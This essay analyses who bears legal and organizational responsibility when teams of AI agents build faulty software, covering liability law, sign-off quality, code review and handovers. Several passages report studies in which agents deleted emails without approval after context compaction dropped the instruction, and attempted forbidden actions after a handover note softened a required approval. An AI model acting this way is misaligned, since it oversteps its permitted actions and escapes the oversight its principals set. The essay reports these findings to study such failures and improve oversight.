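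A company's knowledge is harder to determine when each employee knows only some of the facts. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that from one branch by handing a single teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals on time. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all." The jury convicted the bank but acquitted its two head tellers of helping it break the law.

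The bank argued that this "collective knowledge" instruction invited the jury to convict it for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit disagreed, because companies divide knowledge among their employees and could otherwise use that division to plead ignorance. The government also had to prove wilfulness, by showing either that an employee wilfully failed to file or that there was "flagrant organizational indifference." One former teller testified that a head teller knew of the duty and chose not to report the customer because he was "a good customer." The bank might well have lost even if the jury had not combined what different employees knew, so I would not put too much weight on the case.

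Courts have disagreed about whether an organization's knowledge can be established by combining what its employees knew separately. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government pool the knowledge of innocent employees to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

Courts have not settled whether information held by a subagent could count as the firm's knowledge. Suppose the subagent that wrote the test had the customers' contract terms and noted in its trace that the rule did not match them, but no person ever saw the note. If an employee had written it, a court would probably treat the insurer as knowing about the mismatch. Because a subagent is not a person, a court would more likely treat the trace as a document in the insurer's files and ask whether a careful firm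 would have read it. A firm could reasonably argue that its AI agents write more than its staff can read.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a simpler program, which traded cryptocurrency and had sold some at about 250 times the market price. The outcome depended on whether the program's owner knew the buyers were making a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer had known, since the program could only follow fixed instructions. This approach works badly for an AI agent, because nobody at the insurer wrote the steps its subagents took.

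There is a decent argument for treating a firm as knowing what its AI subagents write in their notes. This stops firms from profiting by delegating work and staying ignorant, which they can do with AI agents as easily as with employees. But traces also contain guesses and errors, and it seems harsh to charge a firm with knowing every guess that turned out to be true. "Flagrant indifference" looks like a better test here because it requires no theory of what software knows. A court could ask whether the firm had any way for warnings in a trace to reach a person.

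### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers software placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A firm that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so the insurer could not avoid liability merely because it never sold the refund program.

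The customers would still get nothing under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive covers death and injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. Its preamble excludes pure economic loss, such as a $40 overcharge. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), firms selling AI agents will likewise be liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and the bank JPMorgan leaves its AI agent's losses with the customer.

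The visitor would do much better in Europe. Nobody would have to find out which member wrote the rule, because the visitor would have to prove only a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. Once the visitor has made the claim plausible, the court can order the boiler maker to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand. If the boiler maker doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one after an obvious malfunction in normal use, which should cover an exploding boiler. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the visitor cannot prove but has shown to be likely. The boiler maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

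The boiler maker and the supplier of a defective component can be jointly and severally liable, and they cannot limit their liability to the visitor by contract. If the contracting firm's code counts as a component, the firm has a defence, but it must prove that the defect came from the boiler maker's design or instructions. The best proof would be the orchestrator's messages to its two subagents, but the firm has erased its copies.

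The directive has a gap here, because a defendant must disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal." A firm that erased its logs on a routine schedule can argue that it has withheld nothing. The presumption for excessive difficulty may help the visitor, but courts will have to decide how much. The time limits for suing are also much longer than the firm's retention period. An injured person can generally sue up to ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly, but the contracting firm keeps its logs for 30 days.

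Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who follow the directive, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany scheduled its parliamentary vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the resulting law applies from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

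Delay in putting a directive into national law matters because a directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. A visitor injured in a country that has missed the deadline may have to rely on its older rules. The new national laws will also differ. Lanphear and colleagues found that Finland and Sweden had dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, so claimants there might have to show difficulties, but not excessive ones.

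A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with claims that depend on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. National law would have determined which kinds of loss were recoverable, so the directive could have covered some purely financial losses. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and renewed calls for legislation. The parliament is divided, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

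### Lost logs in American courts

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence, such as logs. It applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep information it should have preserved for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure that harm, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost logs were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the whole case against that party, only after finding that it intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

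The contracting firm would almost certainly escape this rule, because it erased the logs long before the insurer discovered the error. Unless the firm had earlier warning of a dispute, it had no duty under the rule to keep them. A complaint on day 20 would have required the firm to suspend the deletion. The insurer should also check its own systems, which may still hold the messages the orchestrator sent to the two subagents and the reports they returned.

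A separate statutory or contractual duty to keep logs could help the insurer, but breaking it would not by itself prove the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for its severe sanctions.

### Does shifting the burden punish the innocent?

When no one can show which member caused the harm, courts sometimes hold members liable who may not have caused it. After the first *Ybarra* appeal, the case went to a second trial. The defendants who had attended Ybarra testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury, and some of them were probably telling the truth. The judge still found against every defendant, as the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949) records.

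The usual reply is that defendants can protect themselves by keeping records. That would not have been much use to a nurse in 1939, but the argument is stronger for AI agents, which can log their work as they do it. If the contracting firm had logs showing that its subagents correctly followed a faulty message from the orchestrator, it would have a strong defence. If it had no such logs, a court that shifted the burden of proof could hold it liable for the whole loss.

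A rule rewards record-keeping only if deleting logs leaves a firm no better off than producing them. Under Rule 37(e), and perhaps under the Product Liability Directive, a firm that expects its logs to look bad does better to erase them early. Presuming the worst about logs that a firm chose not to keep would remove this advantage, but it would sometimes penalize a firm that was only clearing out old records.

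That burden seems acceptable for a firm that decides how long to keep its logs and can insure against the risk. It is much harder to justify for the staff engineer, who had no say over the contracting firm's 30-day limit and could not explain what its deleted subagents had done.

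## What does a sign-off establish when the approver did not do the work?

The staff engineer in the refund case approved the release, and the log presumably shows a name, a time and the word "approved". That is good evidence that someone using the engineer's account let the change go live, but much weaker evidence that anyone checked the refund rule.

A signature can mean at least four things: that the signer did the work, directed it by setting the requirements and making the main decisions, checked the result without having done either, or only accepted a risk on an organisation's behalf. US federal agencies use the last kind explicitly. Before a computer system goes into service, a senior official, who is not expected to have tested it, signs an authorisation to operate, which records that the agency accepts the remaining risk.

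An official can properly accept a risk without reading any code, as long as someone has described the risk honestly, but a reviewer has to read the code to check it. If a log records both accepting a risk and checking code as "approved", people will confuse the two. The insurer's managers may have believed that the staff engineer had checked the program, while the staff engineer meant only that the tests had passed and a colleague had reviewed it.

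Asking the approver may be the only way to find out what a sign-off establishes. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of AI-built code at a fintech startup, surveyed the company's two engineers because the records could not show how they reviewed changes. The questions covered whether they read every changed line and whether they knew when an AI agent had prepared a change that came from a colleague's account.

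### The engineer's seal

American engineers work under one of the strictest rules about signatures. In North Carolina, an engineer may sign or seal a plan only after having been in "responsible charge" of the work. The state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) apply this rule to AI. The engineer must take part in reviewing the work while it is in progress, have the authority to change or reject it, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The engineer must also keep records of the AI program's inputs and outputs and be able to reproduce the result without it. Training material from NCDOT, the state's transport department, warns engineers that it is up to them to demonstrate responsible charge.

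*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from a board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), considers a hypothetical Engineer A, whose mentor has retired. The engineer uses AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the site's infrastructure. The engineer checks the report against journal articles but gives the design only a cursory review, and the client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board accepted that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, though it criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private data and leaving out citations. It found that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the design and had acted unethically by sealing it.

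NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires active engagement "from conception to completion". An engineer who takes no part in the design and only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them does not meet it. Taken literally, this would rule out much of the current use of AI agents, since an engineer who gives an orchestrator a task and reads the result hours later was not engaged while the work was done. NSPE's board seems a little more flexible in practice. It compares AI to an engineering intern, whose solution a supervisor may accept after setting the constraints, challenging the result and understanding it. In an older case, NSPE held that a chief engineer should not seal plans that he had neither prepared nor checked in detail, which leaves some room for a manager who does check in detail.

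Doing the work is not enough either. In another NSPE case, a public agency wants the engineer who drafted and reviewed a set of drawings to seal them. The engineer objects because neither they nor their firm had made any engineering decisions on the project.

Neither engineer at the insurer would meet this standard. The contract engineer reviewed the code only after the subagents had written it, and the staff engineer joined even later. The product manager ordered the change but probably could not have judged the program, so it seems nobody was in responsible charge. Most software developers have no engineering licence and the refund program needed no seal, but an insurer could choose to adopt the rule by letting only the person who wrote the orchestrator's instructions and followed the work approve the result. It is still unclear how far the old rule can extend. NSPE's *AI and the Licensed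 Engineer* (2026) describes a working group that is studying how AI agents affect engineers' obligations.

### What lawyers must do before they sign

Lawyers can delegate more freely. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states adopt with changes, cover the supervision of other lawyers in Rule 5.1 and help from people who are not lawyers in Rule 5.3. Under both, a firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to set up measures that give reasonable assurance of proper conduct, and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that each person they supervise complies. A supervisor who does this has met the duty even if a junior lawyer commits misconduct. The supervisor becomes responsible for that misconduct by ordering it, knowingly ratifying it, or learning of it while there is still time to limit the damage and failing to act.

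In 2012 the American Bar Association changed the title of Rule 5.3 from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which made the rule easier to apply to outside services and software. Its Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies the rule to generative AI. Managers must set clear policies on which uses the firm permits, and supervisors must make sure staff are trained and follow their professional duties. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested an AI tool on a subset of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not necessarily read every remaining contract.

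A lawyer who signs a court filing makes a more specific promise. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. LoDuca had trusted a colleague of many years, much as the staff engineer may have trusted the contract engineer.

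The lawyers' approach would suit the insurer better than the engineers', provided that it samples refunds rather than code. Reading a tenth of the code would probably miss a single wrong rule. Working out some refunds by hand would be a much better test, because the same rule affects thousands of customers. If the rule affected one customer in ten, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one affected customer. Checking refunds by hand would also partly meet North Carolina's requirement that an engineer can reproduce the result without AI.

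### Amazon's outages

Amazon reportedly turned to sign-off after a series of outages, although the company disputes much of the story. In December 2025, an interruption hit Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times linked the interruption to Amazon's AI coding tools. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the newspaper reported that the tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

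Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Even so, it then made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems.

Amazon's retail site had worse trouble in March 2026, when an outage on March 2 reportedly lost 120,000 orders and another on March 5 lost 6.3 million, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Ahead of a meeting on March 10, a briefing obtained by the Financial Times linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a new rule under which junior and mid-level engineers would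 need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that someone removed the reference to AI from a meeting document before the meeting took place.

*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Amazon's denial that it required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted work. In its public reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, and NDTV reports that engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before release. That could be consistent with Amazon's denial, because a company can require two reviews of every critical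 change without singling out AI. But the reports that senior engineers had to approve AI-assisted work still conflict with the denial.

If Amazon's account is correct, a sign-off rule limited to AI-written code would have missed the one incident that involved AI. A broader rule might have caught it, but only if the senior engineer had asked where the advice came from and known that the wiki was out of date.

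### How much can an approver catch?

The contract engineer got through 1,400 lines in 12 minutes, a rate of 7,000 lines an hour. Smart Bear, a company that sells code review software, analysed 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at the network company Cisco. It concluded in 2006 that nobody should review more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and that above 1,000, a seventh of the engineer's rate, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all, according to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. At 400 lines an hour, the review would have taken three and a half hours. Smart Bear also said nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, so the engineer would have needed four sessions.

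Smart Bear expected new code to contain at least 50 defects per thousand lines, and reviewers to find about 15 an hour. At those rates, the refund program would have had about 70 defects, and a 12-minute review would have found about three. The figures are old and describe code written by people, so they are only a rough guide.

A slow review can miss defects too. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Developers who reviewed their own code at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in it. If the result also holds for reviewing someone else's code, the contract engineer could have spent seven hours on the refund program and still had a substantial chance of missing the wrong rule.

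In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions explained that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a confident sign-off is poor evidence that the code is right.

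Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference may be time spent fixing what they had found. Skill also seemed to matter, since advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. One task, which involved approved, refunded and cancelled charges, was quite similar to the refund case. Participants caught its defect 75 percent of the time, more than in any other task, but they had only one function to examine, which is much easier than reading 1,400 lines.

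The experiment also suggests that a visible failure does not keep people alert for long. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but a firm that tightens its reviews after an outage should probably not expect the extra care to last.

Reviewers at work seem to become less strict about AI-written code with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Better AI models could explain some of this, but the change followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date. Over the same period, approval rates for people's code in the same projects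 fell. According to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), some AI-written code gets no review, and the code that people do review goes through 11.8 percent more rounds than human-written code.

People may still catch mistakes that AI agents miss. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead AI agent and several specialist ones in a laboratory. Over three experiments, the person detected only 12, 12 and 26 percent of the specialists' errors. The AI agents caught many errors themselves by reading code and logs, while the person noticed when a result made no scientific sense. In one case, the person saw that the measurements had shifted towards the wrong structure, and the AI agents then found and corrected a bias in how they chose what to measure. Someone at the insurer who knew roughly what a refund should be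 could have checked the results in the same way, without reading the code.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged an AI system's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right. It concludes that giving people meaningful help to judge better is not straightforward. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. Professionals who could lose their jobs may be more careful than laboratory volunteers, or more hurried.

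### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The person's reputation or career suffers, while the system and the firm behind it look sound.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators thought it was closed because an indicator light had gone out, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent power to the valve. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and early accounts blamed them for it. The insurer's staff engineer had similarly poor information, because the passing test showed that the program agreed with the test, and both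 contained the same mistake.

The approval does not record the facts that determine whether the staff engineer is in a moral crumple zone. If managers expected a signature within the hour, and nobody had ever held up a release, the engineer had little real control. If the engineer could have taken two days but did not bother, the engineer deserves the blame. Thompson's test from the first section, based on whether a person had the excuse of ignorance or compulsion, helps separate these cases. The engineer did not know about the wrong rule, but if the log showed the time, the engineer must have been able to see that 12 minutes was too short.

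Elish's idea is also a reason to question the phrase "user error". An AWS engineer may well have misconfigured the access controls, but somebody at Amazon had also decided that one person could make such a change alone. Amazon partly accepts this. It said in its March statement that its systems let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have, and it had changed the system in December by adding peer review.

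Professional rules can leave approvers to take the blame for a system's failures if they impose responsibility without giving approvers control over the work. According to a course description from NSPE, "the software generated it" has never been a defence for a licensed engineer. That standard is fair to an engineer who directed the work and could have withheld the seal, but it would be unfair to a senior engineer who had to approve 40 AI-assisted changes in one morning.

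### When is an approval worth having?

Firms should still keep sign-off. Requiring a named person to approve a release gives that person a duty to look at it and stops everyone from assuming that someone else has. The approver also has a reason to be careful, because they can be questioned or disciplined afterwards. Courts have kept sanctioning lawyers for invented citations since LoDuca was fined, so this incentive has limits. A more dependable benefit is that the work stops until someone approves it. One refusal at that point would have saved 3,000 of the insurer's customers from the overcharge, and without sign-off the insurer might never have had that chance.

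For a sign-off to be useful, the approver needs enough time to review the work, and a firm can estimate how much. At 400 lines of code an hour, a person who reviews for four hours a day can cover 1,600 lines. If AI agents write 10,000 lines a day, the firm needs more reviewers, less code or a way to decide what to leave unread. Average accuracy is a poor guide to that choice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

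The approver also has to be competent in the right subject. The refund program needed someone who understood the customers' contracts as well as someone who could read code. A senior job title doesn't guarantee either skill, which is a weakness in the rule Amazon reportedly adopted.

Information is harder to provide, because much of it is no longer visible when the approver arrives. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and must supervise the work as it happens. Engineers call something close to this responsible charge. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody can approve every action of an AI agent on a long task. A reasonable compromise is for a person to approve the refund rule before any subagent writes code, and to see the orchestrator's messages and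 the tests before release. The insurer should also have had someone write the test from the contracts, without seeing the program. Warning approvers about over-reliance, as the European Union's AI Act does, is unlikely to be enough, because the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew the checks were incomplete.

A sign-off should state what the signer examined. North Carolina allows several professionals to certify the same work if each notes under the seal which part they are certifying. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) take full responsibility for *More Effort or a Different Model?*, for which an AI agent did the analysis and drafting, but they disclose that each of them checked 30 of the 90 software patches in the study and that no person checked some of the other classifications. Had the staff engineer written "tests pass, code not read", the insurer might have stopped the release, and the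 engineer would have had a fairer record to defend.

Finally, the approver must be able to refuse. Having a "reject" button is not enough if using it means missing a deadline and explaining the delay to an angry manager. A firm can look at how often its approvers send work back and what happens to them when they do. It can also plant known errors in some changes and remove them before release, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to scans. If the approvers pass nearly all of the planted errors, their signatures show that the firm accepted a risk, and the firm should stop calling those signatures checks.

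## What happens to a duty when the member who held it leaves?

A sign-off happens once, but for as long as the refund program runs, somebody has to notice when customers complain, correct the program and answer a regulator's questions. On the day of the release, these duties probably fell to the product manager, who later moved to another post.

A handover has to transfer four things: the task, the knowledge needed to do it, the power to act, and the duty to answer for the result. Any of them can be left out. The new manager's list of jobs may omit checking refunds. Or the new manager may check too few refunds because they don't know that a reviewer spent only 12 minutes on the code. A manager who finds the error may lack permission to stop the program, while the old manager's account still has it. And nobody answers for the program if each manager thinks the other is responsible for it.

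Only part of the duty to answer can pass to a successor. The successor can answer for what happens after they take over, including anything they should have asked about and didn't. But the product manager still has to explain the original order, because nobody else gave it.

### Emergency crews, hospitals and banks

American emergency services expect the person in charge of a long fire or flood to change, perhaps several times. Their Incident Command System assigns duties to positions, such as incident commander, so a duty still exists when the person who held it goes home. According to *NIMS Management Characteristic*, training material from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), every transfer of command should include a briefing on what the new commander needs to continue safely, and everyone working on the incident should learn of the change. FEMA's *Transfer of Command Procedures*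 recommends a face-to-face briefing and an announcement of the exact date and time of the transfer, which makes it clear who was in charge at any given time.

FEMA's *Lesson 7 Overview* states that a more qualified person does not take command merely by arriving. Software teams could use that rule, since a senior engineer who joins a discussion halfway through can leave everyone unsure who is deciding. The insurer would have gained more from FEMA's rule for the end of an incident, when the commander transfers responsibility to the "home agency". A team that disbands also needs someone to take over its remaining duties.

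Emergency crews have an advantage over software teams because people at a fire soon notice if nobody is in command, while an unwatched refund program goes unnoticed. Hospital shift changes are a closer comparison, because a doctor who misses something during one may not find out until much later.

Hospitals have also measured whether better handovers help. In the five-part I-PASS method, the outgoing doctor covers how ill the patient is, the history of the case, the jobs still to do, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then restates the main points (*Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*). Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced the method to trainee doctors at nine hospitals, along with training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep doctors using it (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*,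 2014). Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events fell from 4.7 to 3.3 (Soon, *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?*). Handovers did not take significantly longer (The Hospitalist, 2015).

The study compared the same hospitals before and after, with no control group, so something else may have caused part of the fall. It also can't separate the effect of the five-part list from that of the training. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung et al., 2022) examined 705 handovers and found that most of the required information was still better recorded after 18 months. It found no significant change in readmissions, but may have been too small to detect one. Even so, the receiver's restatement seems worth copying, because it takes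 only a minute and a successor who has repeated the open problems aloud can't later deny having heard them.

British finance goes further and regulates the handover of managers' duties. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager has a statement of their responsibilities, and the firm must keep a map of who holds what. *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, requires the map to be up to date at all times and to explain how managers share or divide a duty. The map should also show that every duty has a holder. Insurers must keep each old version for six or ten years, depending on their type, so the regulator can identify who held a duty on a given date even if that person has since left.

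When a new senior manager starts, the firm must take all reasonable steps to supply the information the manager could reasonably expect. Under FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*, this should include unresolved possible breaches and "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures." The predecessor should contribute, perhaps by writing a handover certificate. According to TISA's *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will (December 2019)*, that is impossible if the predecessor has died or fallen seriously ill, so many firms have their senior managers keep a "living will", a running account of current problems. A living will suits AI agents better than a certificate, because a program can end an agent without warning.

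Senior managers remain answerable for their past work after they leave. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which runs the regime with the FCA, fined Carlos Abarca, by then a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. The fine was for the supervision of an outside supplier during a failed computer migration five years earlier. Firms must also ask previous employers for references before filling certain posts. The FCA has cut the time former employers should take to reply from six weeks to four. Linklaters, a law firm, says the old employer should consider mentioning an internal investigation into someone's conduct if the person left before it ended. These rules would probably not cover the contract engineer, so the next client might never hear about the 12-minute review.

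The regime is designed for posts that last months or years. Since April 2026 firms have had up to six months to notify regulators of changes to statements and maps, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead*. A team of AI agents could form and disband hundreds of times in that period.

### What one AI agent receives from another

When a member leaves, an AI agent can take over their task and the knowledge and access that go with it, although it often doesn't receive all of the knowledge. It cannot take over the duty to answer for the work, because nobody can sue or discipline it, so a person or firm has to keep that duty throughout.

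A new instance learns about its predecessor's work only from the files and messages. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted an AI agent partway through 75 programming tasks and had other agents finish the work. Some successors received only the files, while others also got the full trace or written notes. With a trace or notes, the median number of steps fell by 20 to 59 percent. Success rates rose less. When the successor ran on the same model as the predecessor, it solved 46.4 percent of the tasks from the files alone and 52.5 percent with the trace. An AI agent can therefore often finish a job without learning why its predecessor made a change, so nobody may notice that the reasons are missing.

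Long-running AI agents go through a kind of handover without being replaced. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, the program pauses, a model summarizes it, and the work resumes from the summary (*Slipstream*, 2026). This is called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked an AI agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction. The agent ran on a fairly weak open model from 2025, so the exact rate is probably out of date.

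Stronger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real programming sessions. The summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work, and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Suppose the product manager had told the orchestrator not to touch refunds under older contracts. At these rates, a summary would be about six times as likely to lose that instruction as a feature of the new program. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped nearly all three.

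Writing summaries from earlier summaries causes much of the knowledge loss when members are replaced. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight AI agents took turns playing one round each of an unfamiliar game, each leaving a 300-character note for the next. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as a single AI agent with its full history learned in four. Replacing the player did not reduce learning if the newcomer received the complete record. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where the loss was greatest. A firm should therefore keep the original record at least until the last handover and write each summary from it.

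A handover can also weaken a warning without removing it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents office tasks with an obstacle, such as a missing security approval. In one example, the handover note still mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the next AI agent acknowledged that the approval was missing but tried to send the document anyway. Under what Sun and colleagues call "ownership deferral", the receiving AI agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8 percent of cases, compared with none when it received the original warning.

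Sun and colleagues repaired a set of damaged notes, which had led to forbidden actions 85.2 percent of the time, by adding an explicit stop, the unmet condition, the person or body able to resolve it, and a safe alternative. The rate of forbidden actions fell to zero. It stayed there when they left out the name of the person or body, but rose to 7 percent when they left out the explicit stop. So naming an owner may do little to restrain an AI agent, though people still need the name to know whom to ask.

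### Old keys and new models

Deleting a subagent does not cancel its access. Programs usually identify themselves with a key, a string of characters that works for anyone who presents it until it expires or somebody revokes it. If the insurer gave a subagent a permanent key to the refund database for an afternoon's work, the key would still work on day 90, and anyone who used it would appear in the logs as a subagent that no longer existed. Keys that expire when the task ends prevent this. When a person hands over a duty, the firm should end their access and start their successor's at the announced handover time.

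A model update has the opposite effect, because access moves without anyone deciding that it should. The new model takes over the orchestrator's name, permissions and unfinished work, usually without a briefing or an announcement to the team. Liu's finding that changing players does no harm is only partly reassuring, since each chain used one model throughout. KC and Budathoki passed tasks between different models and found that the best form of handover depended on which model received it, so instructions that the old orchestrator handled well may not suit the new one.

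It would be sensible to treat an update as one member leaving and another arriving. The orchestrator could restate its open tasks and restrictions after the update, as a doctor does under I-PASS, and a person could compare the restatement with the original instructions. This would not catch a restriction missing from those instructions.

### The refund program on day 90

On day 90, most duties to explain past work still belonged to someone. The staff engineer could answer for the sign-off, and the product manager, who now had another job, could answer for the order. The contract engineer could still explain the review, but the insurer might be unable to compel an answer. Each firm remained answerable for the AI agents it had run, though the contracting firm no longer had the logs it needed to give a useful account.

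The duties left vacant were those still to be carried out. If the insurer arranged no handover, nobody had to check refunds against the contracts after the product manager moved, or follow up doubts from the hurried review after the contract engineer left. The orchestrator may have been assigned to maintain the program, but after the update no person had a duty to make sure it still had the original conditions. The staff engineer was there throughout, but approving a release does not oblige someone to monitor it for three months.

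If the overcharges came at a steady rate, finding the error on day 30 would have spared 2,000 customers and saved the insurer $80,000 in repayments. A check a few days earlier would also have left time to stop the contracting firm from erasing its logs.

### One named owner

An obvious remedy is to name one person who owns the whole task, from the first instruction until the program is retired or another named person accepts ownership. The owner doesn't have to do the work or approve every step, but has to know who is doing it and what remains unresolved. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that even Britain's detailed rules prescribe no senior manager responsibility for AI, which leaves firms to arrange this themselves.

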